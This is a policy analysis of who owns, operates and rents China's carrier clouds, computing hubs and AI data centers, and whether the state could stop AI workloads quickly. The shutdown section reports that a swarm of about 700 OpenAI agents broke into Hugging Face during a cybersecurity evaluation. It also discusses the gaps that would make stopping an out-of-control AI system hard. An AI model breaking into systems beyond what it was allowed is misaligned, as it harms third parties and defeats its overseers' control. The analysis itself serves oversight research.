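# State-owned carrier clouds and national computing hubs in China: who runs them and whether the state could shut them down

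## What are China's carrier clouds, computing hubs and intelligent computing centers?

The Chinese state owns, sponsors or plans computing capacity for artificial intelligence mainly through carrier clouds, national computing hubs and local intelligent computing centers. A carrier cloud is the computing service that one of the three centrally state-owned telecom operators, or carriers (China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom), sells from data centers it owns, leases or connects to its network. A national computing hub is one of eight regions toward which the central government steers data-center construction. A local intelligent computing center is an AI data center that a provincial, city or district government, or a company it owns, initiated or paid for.

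"Intelligent computing" is the official Chinese term for computing on AI accelerator chips. In the glossary of its 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) divides all computing power into general-purpose computing, supercomputing and intelligent computing, and adds the three together to get the national total. The glossary describes an intelligent computing center as combining ordinary processors with accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs), and supplying the computing, data and algorithms for training and running AI models.

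Much of this capacity belongs to the state or depends on its money, but whether the state could switch it off in an emergency, for instance if an AI system running on it were acting outside human control, depends on who holds which part of the hardware. The three categories do not specify that.

### Three categories that overlap

The hubs date from February 2022, when the government launched East Data, West Computing, a program to process data from the crowded eastern seaboard in regions with more land and cheaper, cleaner power. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, lists eight hubs. Four are big urban regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao area, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The others are Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. Within the hubs, planners marked out ten clusters where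 the data centers are supposed to be built, according to udn's *習近平赴內蒙古考察 要求搞好「算力中心」建設*.

Irene and Nick cite 2025 figures from a research institute under MIIT showing that, despite the program's name, the three provinces with the most chips are all in the east (Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu). Guizhou and Inner Mongolia rank fourth and fifth. Irene and Nick argue that the planners overrated cheap electricity. Electricity may be 70% of a data center's operating costs, but on one estimate for a 400-megawatt facility, it is only about 5% of the total cost over three years, including construction and chips.

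A hub is a planning zone that nobody owns. Ulanqab, a city in the Inner Mongolia hub, had attracted 89 data-center projects by the end of June 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布*. The companies behind them include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek and the American company Apple, most of them private firms.

Local centers are spread far more widely than the hubs. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) describes one in Hubei, which is not one of the hubs. The center is in Lichuan, a mountain city with few universities but plenty of hydropower, and serves tourism, government offices and a neighboring satellite ground station. Irene and Nick cite a count from the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* of nearly 150 intelligent computing center projects in operation by late 2024, with nearly 400 more under construction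 or planned. Local governments did not sponsor all of these, but the count gives some idea of how many separate sites a shutdown order might have to reach.

The categories also overlap. A carrier may run a city's computing center inside a national hub, in which case the same servers belong to all three categories and will be counted more than once if the categories are added up. *《駐京專電》丁薛祥調研算力網建設* (黃) shows how mixed a hub can be. It lists the computing facilities that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in May 2026. They included a public AI computing center in Beijing, a China Unicom data center in Langfang, a China Mobile intelligent computing center in Hohhot, a Hohhot base that bears the name of Hefei, a city in the eastern province of Anhui, and a site in Ulanqab belonging to the company Zhongjin Data.

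### Owner, operator, tenant

Suppose a city in Guizhou builds an AI data center. A company owned by the city buys the servers but has no engineers who can run them, so it hires China Telecom to do it. A start-up in Shenzhen then rents a thousand of the chips to train a model. The city's company is the owner, China Telecom is the operator and the start-up is the tenant. If China Telecom also sells the spare capacity to its own cloud customers, the servers become part of a carrier cloud, although the city's company still owns them.

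The split can go further, because a data center is a stack of layers, and a different party may control each one.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who might hold it in the Guizhou example |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Halls, cooling, grid connection, backup generators | A local property developer and the regional grid company |
| Network | Links inside the building and fiber lines to the outside | China Telecom, perhaps with a second carrier as backup |
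| Servers | Machines with AI chips, memory and storage | The city's company |
| Control plane | Management software through which the operator starts, stops and assigns computing jobs | China Telecom, perhaps on software that a contractor supplies and maintains |
| Customer jobs | The programs that train a model or answer its users | The start-up in Shenzhen |

Each party can stop different things, depending on which layer it controls. The grid company can cut power to the whole building, including servers that hold unrelated data such as hospital records, but the servers will keep running until the backup generators run out of fuel or someone shuts them off. China Telecom can use the control plane to end one customer's jobs without affecting other customers. The start-up can stop its own job if it still has control of it. The city's company owns the machines but may have no access to these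 controls, in which case it would have to call the operator.

### Measuring, monitoring and scheduling

Chinese officials measure computing capacity in EFLOPS. One EFLOPS is a billion billion (10^18) calculations a second, or 1,000 PFLOPS, and MIIT's glossary equates it with about 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million laptops. An EFLOPS figure means little without the precision of the numbers used in the calculations. AI chips do many more calculations a second on 16-bit numbers (FP16) than on 32-bit ones (FP32), so the same machines have a much higher total at FP16. Press reports often omit the precision. For example, udn's *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* (2026) puts China's intelligent computing capacity at 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026 without stating the precision.

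Monitoring means receiving data about a facility's capacity and use, without the ability to change what it runs. Scheduling means directing computing jobs to facilities that have agreed to accept them. People's Daily Online's *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (2025) gives a simple example of scheduling: a healthcare company in Beijing ran an AI task on machines in Ningxia for 10,000 yuan, when buying and maintaining its own servers would have cost more than 2 million. The national platform matched a willing customer with a willing supplier, and the power to place jobs this way does not imply a power to stop them. Chinese officials usually mention monitoring and scheduling together. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026), for example, reports that Ding called in May for both to be stronger.

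### The public bodies

Five central bodies matter most, and none oversees the whole field. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the top economic planner, mapped out the hubs in 2022 and focuses on where capacity goes and whether provinces are wasting money. The National Data Administration (NDA), set up under the NDRC in 2023, coordinates data policy and the plan for a national computing network. Provinces also have their own data bureaus. In remarks reported by udn, an official at Hubei's bureau named chip design and healthcare among the province's main users of computing, based on claims for its computing vouchers.

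MIIT regulates the telecom industry and runs the national computing platform that the Ningxia job went through. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) oversees internet content and much of data and network security. It shares staff and offices with the Communist Party's central cyberspace commission, so it is both a state regulator and a party organ. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as the central government's shareholder in the companies that the government owns directly, including the three carriers. The company that owns the servers in the Guizhou example answers to the city, not to SASAC.

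MIIT, the cyberspace commission's office, SASAC, the education ministry, the health commission and the central bank all signed the 2023 action plan. Such joint documents are normal in China. They show agreement on goals but leave open which body would act first in an emergency.

### Policy from 2022 to October 2026

Early policy focused on building capacity. The hubs of 2022 were followed in October 2023 by an action plan in which MIIT and its partners aimed for more than 300 EFLOPS of total computing power by 2025, with 35% of it, or about 105 EFLOPS, for intelligent computing. The September 2026 figure for intelligent computing is about 25 times as high, a large enough gap that a change in the precision used for the count may explain part of it. The plan also set a goal of 50 intelligent computing centers by 2025 and told officials to examine new projects more closely in areas where less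 than half of the rack space was in use. It called for a mechanism to monitor the computing network, but only for exploring the construction of a multi-level scheduling platform. In December 2023, the NDRC, the NDA and other bodies issued a document on deepening East Data, West Computing and building an integrated national network.

By 2025 the planners were worried about excess. In August, Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, told reporters that the government would "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" in AI and wanted provinces to build on their own strengths (Fortune, 2025).

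In April 2026 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group of about two dozen people, upgraded the computing network to basic infrastructure. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) lists it as one of "six networks", alongside water, new power grids, new telecommunications, underground city pipelines and logistics. Premier Li Qiang's cabinet reviewed progress on July 20 and asked for more attention to management and operation as well as construction, according to People's Daily (2026). This suggests that the leadership thought the operation of these networks had lagged behind their construction.

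On October 9, 2026 the party's Central Committee and the State Council (the cabinet) issued *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*, named after Xi Jinping's term for growth that comes from advanced technology. Some reports describe it as guidelines for a national computing network, but its 19 tasks range from patent damages to the assessment of researchers, according to National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026). Item 9 covers the computing network, along with a national blockchain network. Item 10 may matter more for shutdown, because it calls for technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI secure, reliable and controllable. This is an instruction to create such systems, not evidence that any operator has practiced using them. The document also warns against blind investment and says officials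 will be held accountable for rash projects that cause major losses, according to The Business Times' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026).

A week later, on October 16, Xi visited Ulanqab, which had by then signed 109 computing-center projects (张 and 于, 2026, *总书记考察绿色算力产业 指引因地制宜发展新质生产力*). He praised the industry's prospects and asked for finished projects to run efficiently and the rest to open on schedule. He also said that he worried most about disorderly development, in which everyone rushes in together and later scatters, and he complained of "involution", a Chinese catchword for blind, self-defeating competition. The remarks, quoted at length by 曾 (2026) in *習近平視察內蒙古 算力產業罕見示警盲目內捲*, concerned new technology industries in general, though he made them on a trip to see data centers. Xi's concern was financial, but a rush of local building also leaves behind many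 small owners with hired operators and half-empty halls, who are harder to command than three carriers.

Later that month, the central cyberspace commission issued a national informatization plan through 2030 that again called for faster work on the network, according to Yesky's *《国家信息化“十五五”规划》印发，部署 6G 商用与全国一体化算力网*.

### What a shutdown would require

The case for being able to stop AI computing quickly is that AI agents can do damage before anyone understands what is happening. On July 11–13, 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In an August 2026 investigation, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted about 700 agents that took part in the break-in. OpenAI did not work out until July 20 that its own agents were the likely attackers, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical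 Report* (August 2026).

A shutdown capability is the ability to stop chosen workloads within a stated time, confirm that they have stopped and keep them stopped. Being able to choose the workloads matters because a government that can only black out a whole city will hesitate to do it, and the time limit matters because almost any state can close a data center in a month. The capability requires authority, reach and execution.

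A body has authority if it may lawfully give the order and whoever receives it must obey. State ownership lets the shareholder replace a manager who disobeys, but doing so is slow, and the owner in the Guizhou example is a city.

A shutdown order has reach if it gets to every place where the workload is running, and to someone there who controls the right layer. This requires knowing where those places are, and it could become harder as the network improves. In an article for the party journal *Qiushi* that Ginger River translated in October 2026, the network scientist Liu Yunjie proposes joining the country's centers into what amounts to one immense supercomputer. He cites Chinese tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometers apart was 98% as efficient as training at a single site. If the tests hold up in ordinary use, one job could run in two provinces under two operators, and an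 order to one of them might slow the job without ending it.

Execution happens on site, where staff must answer the call at any hour, find the right jobs among thousands, end them, and check the chips' activity or power draw to confirm that they have stopped. Staff must also keep the jobs from restarting, which is harder because the systems are designed to recover from failures. Operators commonly set their software to restart a failed job from its last saved point. In its 2023 plan, MIIT tells them to keep live standby copies of important systems, avoid single points of failure, and prepare emergency plans for keeping the machines running.

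## How much AI compute do the state carriers have, and who runs it?

The three carriers reported having a combined 228.5 EFLOPS of intelligent computing at the end of 2025, about 14% of the national total. The carriers' figure includes machines that China Mobile rents and machines that other organizations own but connect to a China Telecom platform. It excludes servers that customers own and keep in carrier buildings. The carriers' control over the machines differs in each of these cases, so the figure is a weak guide to how much AI computing they could shut down.

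### What each carrier counts

China Mobile, the largest carrier, reported 92.5 EFLOPS at FP16 precision for 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had 112.7 EFLOPS, according to its *2026 Interim Results* (2026). The company says in a footnote that this total includes both capacity it built and capacity it rents, but it doesn't say how much is rented.

China Telecom owned 46 EFLOPS of computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The announcement also gives a figure of 91 EFLOPS, which includes "accessed" capacity, meaning machines that belong to other organizations but connect to Xirang, the platform China Telecom uses to send computing jobs to data centers around the country. Those machines account for about 45 EFLOPS, nearly half the total.

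By mid-2026, China Telecom owned 70.8 EFLOPS of compute, and its total, including connected capacity, had passed 118.8 EFLOPS, according to its *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026). The capacity it owned grew by 24.8 EFLOPS in six months, while connected capacity grew by only about 3 EFLOPS, to 48. Almost all of the growth was therefore in machines it owns, over which it has the most control.

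China Unicom reported a capacity of 45 EFLOPS in its *Annual Report 2025* and more than 45 EFLOPS in its *2026 Interim Results Announcement* (2026). The figure hardly changed, even though the company spent over 80% more on computing in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The money may have gone into buildings and power first, or the company may not have updated its count. Chairman Dong Xin's statement to shareholders does not specify the numerical precision used to measure capacity or separate owned machines from rented ones.

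| Carrier | End of 2025 (EFLOPS) | Mid-2026 (EFLOPS) | What the figure covers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 92.5 | 112.7 | Self-built and rented | FP16 |
| China Telecom, own machines | 46 | 70.8 | Self-owned | Not given |
| China Telecom, full total | 91 | Over 118.8 | Self-owned and connected | Not given |
| China Unicom | 45 | Over 45 | No breakdown | Not given |

### A share of about 14%

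*China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* (Ning, March 2026) lists 92.5, 91 and 45 EFLOPS for the three carriers, a total of 228.5 EFLOPS. MIIT vice minister Zhang Yunming put the national total for 2025 at 1,590 EFLOPS (China Daily, 2026), which makes the carriers' share 14.4%. If China Telecom's figure includes only the machines it owns, the carriers' total falls to 183.5 EFLOPS and their share to 11.5%.

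The national total has been growing faster than the carriers' capacity. It was 788 EFLOPS at the end of June 2025, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), and about twice that by December. It reached 1,882 EFLOPS by the end of March 2026, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), and 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). The carriers' mid-2026 figures add up to 276.5 EFLOPS, about a fifth more than half a year earlier, but their share of the national total fell to 12.7%.

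The steep doubling in the second half of 2025 suggests that officials may have broadened what they count as well as added machines. MIIT, however, treats the series as continuous. Xinhua (2026) gives the June 2026 figure in FP16 and reports growth of 177% over the year, which matches a direct comparison with 788 EFLOPS.

The 14% is only a rough indication, mainly because the carriers' figures can overlap. If a company in Ningxia rents a cluster to China Mobile for most of the year and connects the idle part to Xirang, both carriers could count some of the same chips, while a careful national count would include them once. The dates also differ. China Telecom gives the 91 EFLOPS "as of now" in a document from late March 2026, so it may include machines that came online after December.

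The carriers' share could also be higher, depending on the precision each carrier used. The National Data Administration puts the national total at 1.59 million PFLOPS at FP16 at the end of 2025. This matches MIIT's figure, and China Mobile also uses FP16. If China Telecom or China Unicom measured its machines at FP32, its FP16 figure would be several times higher and the carriers' share would be well above 14%.

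The national total is also uncertain. Hu Jianbo, the director of the National Institute of Data Development, put it at 2,400 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 50.9% in six months, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). His growth rate implies 1,590 EFLOPS in December, which matches MIIT's figure, but his June total is about 10% higher than MIIT's. The market research firm IDC had forecast only 1,037 EFLOPS for 2025, which would put the carriers' share at 22%.

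By all of these counts, most of China's AI computing capacity is not included in what the carriers report. An order sent only to the three carriers would not reach that capacity, except for any machines housed in their buildings.

For the largest training runs, the number of big clusters may matter more than the total. The National Data Administration counted 42 clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips at the end of 2025. China Telecom reported four clusters of 10,000 chips each by mid-2026, and China Unicom says it has built centers of that size too. A few dozen clusters are far easier to track than hundreds of small centers, although a job that needs fewer chips could run almost anywhere.

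### Servers in the carriers' buildings

Carriers also rent out data center halls with power, cooling and network connections to customers who bring their own servers, an arrangement called colocation. The carriers' EFLOPS figures do not necessarily include these customers' chips, but the carriers control the buildings that house them.

The state carriers' data-center business is larger than their sale of AI computing. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile earned 19.0 billion yuan from data centers and 5.3 billion yuan from intelligent computing services. China Unicom had 1.1 million standard cabinets at the end of 2025, about 8% of the 13.73 million standard racks the National Data Administration counted nationwide, if both use the same unit. Its share of the country's reported intelligent computing is smaller, at less than 3%. China Telecom reports nearly 8 gigawatts of total power capacity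 and 16 data-center campuses in the 100-megawatt class.

In a colocation hall, a carrier can cut the power or the network but usually cannot see or end a particular job. Cutting the power could also stop other, important systems. China Unicom, for example, supports government clouds for more than 180 provinces and municipalities and serves nearly 400,000 corporate customers.

The carriers' own AI machines are busy as well. China Telecom reports that 94% of its intelligent computing capacity is in use, and China Mobile reports more than 90% for the resources it has in service. If these figures are right, an operator that stopped whole clusters to catch one job would interrupt many paying customers and have little spare capacity to move them to.

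### Who does the daily work

Each carrier is a group of companies, and the company that reports the EFLOPS to investors may employ few of the people who look after the servers. China Unicom's state-owned parent holds 36.5% of a company listed in Shanghai. The parent and the Shanghai company together own about 80% of a company listed in Hong Kong, through holding companies in the British Virgin Islands. The Hong Kong company owns all of the mainland operating company. Multiplying the stakes through the chain gives the state parent an economic interest of about 52% in the Hong Kong company, and outside investors hold the rest.

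The network is organized by province. China Unicom has branches in all 31 provinces, autonomous regions and provincial-level cities. According to its annual report, the company develops products centrally, and local teams deliver and operate the services. The people with physical access to the servers therefore likely work for a provincial branch or one of its contractors, even if headquarters designed the system that runs on them.

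China Telecom divides the work between provincial companies and "professional companies", which specialize in a line of business. Its cloud subsidiary, Tianyi Cloud, sells computing under the China Telecom Cloud brand. The group also keeps some capacity close to local users, such as the provincial pools it has set up in Beijing and Jiangsu for inference (running trained models to answer users' requests). China Telecom says it is improving how its provincial and professional companies respond to each other's requests, which suggests that they don't coordinate automatically.

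China Mobile is centralizing control of its computing resources. In the first half of 2026 it set up an Office of Computing Power and redefined the role of its cloud subsidiary, the Cloud Company. It says the aim is unified planning, centralized scheduling and integrated operation. If the change works, one office could find a computing job anywhere in the company's network and tell the right site to end it. The reorganization is only months old, so centralized operation is still more a plan than an established practice.

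Equipment makers supply the chips and their low-level software, including the drivers that let programs use a chip and the tools that report its temperature, errors and activity. When a large cluster fails in an unusual way, the operator will often need the maker's engineers. A carrier that uses several makes of chip therefore depends on several suppliers. Huawei, which makes both telecom equipment and AI chips, is an important supplier.

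China Telecom writes more of the higher layers itself, including CTyunOS, the operating system on its servers, and TeleCloudOS, which manages its cloud. That should make it less dependent on outsiders for the control plane, at least in its own data centers. It is harder to establish who maintains the hardware. In their latest statements to shareholders, none of the three chairmen names the maintenance contractors or says whether Huawei's engineers hold administrator accounts on the carriers' machines.

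AI systems now do part of the work too. For 2025, China Telecom reported having more than 900 AI agents, which it calls "digital employees", to help run its cloud and network. It said they made fault handling 30% more efficient. It rates its cloud and network operations at L4, one step below full autonomy on the telecom industry's scale. China Mobile claims the same level for 21 kinds of task on its communications network, and China Unicom has launched more than 100 security agents.

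These are the companies' own claims, and "L4" may describe only narrow tasks. In an ordinary outage, such agents could speed up the response. But if the emergency were an AI system out of control, staff would have to decide whether to keep trusting agents with access to the control plane, and would need to know how to do the same work by hand.

### What Xirang schedules

Xirang connects many machines that China Telecom doesn't own. In the first half of 2024 it had access to 22 EFLOPS from 39 partners, according to TelecomLead's *China Telecom reveals AI deployment strategy during first-half*. This connected capacity has since grown to about 48 EFLOPS. Version 2.0 works with more than 20 types of chip and uses 16 algorithms to schedule computing, network links and AI models together. China Telecom also offers Xirang to customers for managing their own machines centrally and renting extra capacity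 when they run short.

A platform of this kind usually works on two levels. When a customer asks for, say, 500 chips of a certain type for a week, the upper level searches the free capacity that members have reported, compares prices and network distances, and picks a site. The lower level, which is the site's own management software, then assigns particular chips and starts the job. China Telecom runs both levels in its own data centers. At a partner's site it may run only the upper level, unless the partner has handed over the lower one.

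In a document for investors, China Telecom describes the aim as "full-domain visibility, availability, and controllability of computing power". "Controllability" here could mean anything from placing a job to powering off a server. At a partner's site, China Telecom could stop sending new jobs and could probably cancel the ones it had placed. The partner's own jobs and those of customers who came to it directly would keep running, and Xirang might have no record of them.

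The other two carriers have similar systems. China Mobile has deployed its Computing Network Brain on national, hub and regional computing platforms. China Unicom's Xingluo platform allocates computing across its network, and the company says it has trained and run models across regions on a mixture of chips in large-scale commercial use. Because one company controls every site, a single instruction could cover a whole job that spans regions, which is an advantage over a network of separate owners. Government scheduling platforms sit on top of these company systems and raise separate questions of control.

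### A leasing chain

Several companies may be involved in providing a machine that a carrier rents. Hongjing Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, is one example. Until 2023 its main business was "smart city" systems for customers such as government bodies and state-owned companies. As local governments ran short of money and the property market fell, it moved into AI servers, which brought in 86% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. When it applied to issue new shares, the Shenzhen Stock Exchange sent it questions in November 2025, and its auditor, Huaxing Certified Public Accountants, answered with a long account of the business.

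Hongjing buys high-performance servers, adapts them and links them into clusters. It has paid for some of the servers through finance leases and sale-and-leaseback deals. In a sale and leaseback, a company sells its servers to a finance firm for cash and rents them back so it can keep using them. The legal owner of a server may therefore be a lender with no engineers.

When a cluster is finished, Hongjing either sells the equipment or keeps control of it, maintains the cluster and charges the customer monthly. If it sells, control passes to the customer on acceptance. The clusters it keeps include its own servers and servers that it rents from others and sublets. By the end of September 2025 it was operating about 6,400 PFLOPS this way, up from about 2,000 in mid-2025.

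Hongjing's main customer is a firm that Huaxing calls only "Company X". Company X and its subsidiaries accounted for 84% of Hongjing's computing revenue in 2024. Huaxing describes Company X as a leading operator of intelligent computing centers with contracts worth more than 10 billion yuan, and its customers include AI model developers, cloud firms and telecom operators.

A carrier could thus sell its customers time on a server it gets from Company X, which gets it from Hongjing, which rents it from a lender. Huaxing describes each of these relationships separately, so any one server may not have passed through all of them. But they show that a carrier doesn't necessarily own the servers behind a cloud service sold under its name.

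The building may belong to yet another company, in which case the carrier would sell the computing without controlling the power supply or who can enter. Huaxing lists data-center firms such as GDS and Sinnet as a separate industry group whose strength is their machine halls.

It is less clear who holds the administrator rights, the passwords and permissions needed to stop any job on a machine. When Huaxing writes that Hongjing keeps control of a cluster, it is explaining how Hongjing books its revenue. In accounting, control means the right to decide how an asset is used and to receive its benefits. Hongjing's engineers probably also need administrator access to maintain the cluster. A customer that rents whole servers may have full rights over them too, while one that buys computing as a cloud service can usually manage only its own jobs. The contract would have to specify who may log in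 and shut a machine down.

The exchange questioned the arrangement, asking why customers did not rent servers directly, whether the original leases allowed subletting, and whether Hongjing was effectively only providing finance. It wanted to protect investors, but officials would also need the answers in an emergency.

Hongjing also develops computing platforms for other operators, and this work brought in about 48 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025. A data center can therefore depend on a private contractor for its control plane even if the state owns all the hardware.

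The carrier's position depends on which kind of machine the job is using.

| Type of capacity | Who has title | Who runs the machines | What the carrier could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-built | The carrier | The carrier's cloud subsidiary and local staff, with help from suppliers | Single jobs, whole servers or the power to the building |
| Leased | A leasing company or its lender | The carrier, the leasing company or a contractor, depending on the lease | Its own customers' jobs; the power only if the machines are in its building |
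| Connected | The partner or the partner's lender | The partner or its contractor | New jobs, and probably the jobs it placed there |
| Colocation | The customer or the customer's lender | The customer or its contractor | Power and network, but usually not single jobs |

The most reliable figure for assessing a shutdown is China Telecom's 70.8 EFLOPS, the only capacity that a carrier reports separately as its own. It was about 3% of the national total in mid-2026. China Mobile and China Unicom must own a good deal more between them, but their published totals don't show how much.

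### The $295 billion plan

The carriers' share of AI compute could rise sharply if the government carries out a plan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* summarizes the report. According to Bloomberg's sources, the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centers. The carriers, above all China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of them. Chinese companies, led by Huawei, would supply the vast majority of the technology, including the AI chips. The government would pay mainly by issuing debt, including ultra-long-term special bonds.

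The sources also said the plan was at an early stage. It would bring forward the target date for a nationwide computing network from 2030 to 2028.

The reported plan would average 400 billion yuan a year, about five times the roughly 81 billion yuan a year that the three carriers plan to spend on computing. Ning reports that China Mobile planned to put 37.8 billion yuan into computing networks in 2026, and that China Unicom planned to spend around 35% of a budget of about 50 billion yuan on computing, or 17.5 billion yuan. China Telecom's chairman announced a total budget of 73 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article puts the computing share at 35%, or about 25.6 billion yuan. With almost flat revenue, the carriers would find it hard to pay for a fivefold increase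 themselves, which fits the report that the money would come from government debt.

Officials have since confirmed that they want a large expansion of computing capacity, but they have not confirmed the plan. In September 2026, MIIT published a five-year blueprint for the information and communications sector. It calls for 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure and 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing by the end of 2030, about 4.5 times the capacity of June 2026. The investment figure covers more than AI data centers, so it does not confirm the 2 trillion yuan. China Daily's report on the blueprint does not mention the carriers running most of the new centers, Huawei supplying most of the chips or a 2028 deadline.

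China Mobile had already announced that it would triple its AI computing capacity by 2028 using Chinese chips, according to TelecomTV. This fits the same trend, but it is one company's target.

If the plan goes ahead as Bloomberg described it, two companies that the central government can call directly will run much more of the country's AI computing. It is less clear who would own the servers. Government bonds could pay for servers that belong to the carriers, a new state company or local governments, and the carriers' contracts and powers over the servers would depend on who owned them.

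## Who owns and runs the data centers in the national hubs?

In the national hubs, the carriers' data centers stand alongside those of Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and the big state banks. Most of these companies run their own machines. Hub status affects where they build, how much energy they may use and what they pay for it, but it does not give any government agency access to the servers.

### What hub status changes

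In its 2021 plan for the hubs, nine months before the launch of East Data, West Computing, the NDRC called for large data centers to move to clusters in places with plenty of renewable energy. Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia could each start with one cluster, and the other four hubs with no more than two. Data should take at most 20 milliseconds to travel one way between a cluster and its users, although the hubs limited to one cluster were to begin with work that isn't urgent, such as offline analysis and backups. Companies that built where the NDRC wanted would get help with land, water, network links and energy quotas. Provinces allocate the energy quotas to whole clusters.

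Local governments write the detailed rules and report them to the NDRC, MIIT, the cyberspace commission's office and the National Energy Administration, which assess them. On security, the plan covers detecting data leaks and unusual data flows, but it contains no procedure for stopping a machine or a job.

Inner Mongolia issued its own rules in June 2024. Companies building data centers of 3,000 standard racks or more should put them inside the official cluster, or they lose the region's support. Inside the cluster, they can expect cheap power, at least 80% of it from renewable sources. The region also pays companies to connect their machines to its monitoring and scheduling platform. The payment is 10% of what they earn through the platform, up to 2 million yuan a year. Joining is probably voluntary, since officials would have little reason to pay for something they could order. But they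 published only an abridged version of the rules, and the parts they removed could contain stricter terms.

Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for an Estonian think tank, describes the hubs as "central command and coordination points". "Command" seems too strong, because Hanso himself cites a Beijing industry association's complaint that a lack of national technical guidance is holding back a unified scheduling system. Officials who control land, energy quotas and electricity prices have leverage over a company that hopes to expand, but that pressure takes months to work.

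### Horinger and Ulanqab

Inner Mongolia had 315 EFLOPS of computing power in May 2026, according to Global Times. Of this, 297 EFLOPS was intelligent computing, about one-seventh of the national total. The newspaper doesn't give the numerical precision used for these figures. The region's official cluster is named after Horinger, a new development area outside the regional capital, Hohhot, but it also includes a data-center park in the city of Ulanqab. By August, Horinger had 62 data centers with 150 EFLOPS and Ulanqab had 172 EFLOPS, according to Xinhua figures in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*.

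China Telecom and China Unicom were in Horinger long before it became a hub. China Telecom began building there in 2011, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*, and both companies' parks were running by 2017. China Mobile later added a 6.7-EFLOPS center, which China Daily (2025) called the world's largest single intelligent computing center run by a telecom operator. Unless China Mobile has expanded it since, the center accounts for less than 5% of Horinger's capacity.

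Huawei has much more. The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers by using satellite images to examine their cooling equipment and see whether the fans are turning. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's campus in Horinger had chips equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s by August 2026, drawing 170 megawatts. Huawei owns the chips. It opened the first building in June 2025, and the third, opened in August 2026, roughly doubled the capacity. The campus still has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

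ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a center in Horinger through its cloud arm, Volcano Engine. The design that local planners approved in 2024 gives the first phase four data-center buildings and 100 megawatts of rack power. The Agricultural Bank of China is spending 8.8 billion yuan on a campus for 300,000 servers, according to *Agricultural Bank of China*, a page in Baxtel's data-center directory. Hanso lists the Bank of China and China Construction Bank as investors too. These banks are largely state-owned, but mainly through the finance ministry and a sovereign fund, so an order through SASAC would not apply to them.

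Private cloud companies dominate in Ulanqab. Alibaba Cloud opened its first project there in 2020 and now runs nearly half of the city's data centers, according to an AI-generated digest of Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). The digest also names DeepSeek among the companies that have built there, but this is probably premature. *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek hopes to have the site partly running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Many of the city's signed projects are at a similar stage. In August, more than thirty data centers and many construction sites were visible from the road in its main high-tech zone, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*. The city had signed 109 projects by October.

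The table lists the main sites for which at least the owner or the operator is known.

| Site | Owner | Operator | Tenants or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile center, Horinger | China Mobile | China Mobile | Businesses in transport, healthcare, energy and finance, according to the company |
| China Telecom and China Unicom parks, Hohhot | The two carriers | The two carriers | Corporate customers |
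| Huawei Cloud campus, Horinger | Huawei | Huawei | Probably Huawei and its cloud customers |
| Volcano Engine center, Horinger | ByteDance | ByteDance | Probably ByteDance and its cloud customers |
| Agricultural Bank of China campus, Horinger | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| A 20-EFLOPS center in Horinger | Not public | Inner Mongolia Zhongke Supercomputing Technology | Not public |
| Alibaba Cloud sites, Ulanqab | Probably Alibaba | Alibaba Cloud | Probably Alibaba and its cloud customers |
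| VNET campus, Ulanqab | VNET (buildings), possibly ByteDance (chips) | VNET | Possibly ByteDance |
| China Datang data center, Ulanqab | China Datang, a state power company | Not public | Under construction in 2025 |

VNET is a private company that builds data centers and rents them out. Its Ulanqab campus had 221 megawatts of chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 123,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Epoch AI calls ByteDance's role there speculative. If ByteDance does have that role, the arrangement is colocation, so ByteDance's own engineers would be the ones to end a single job.

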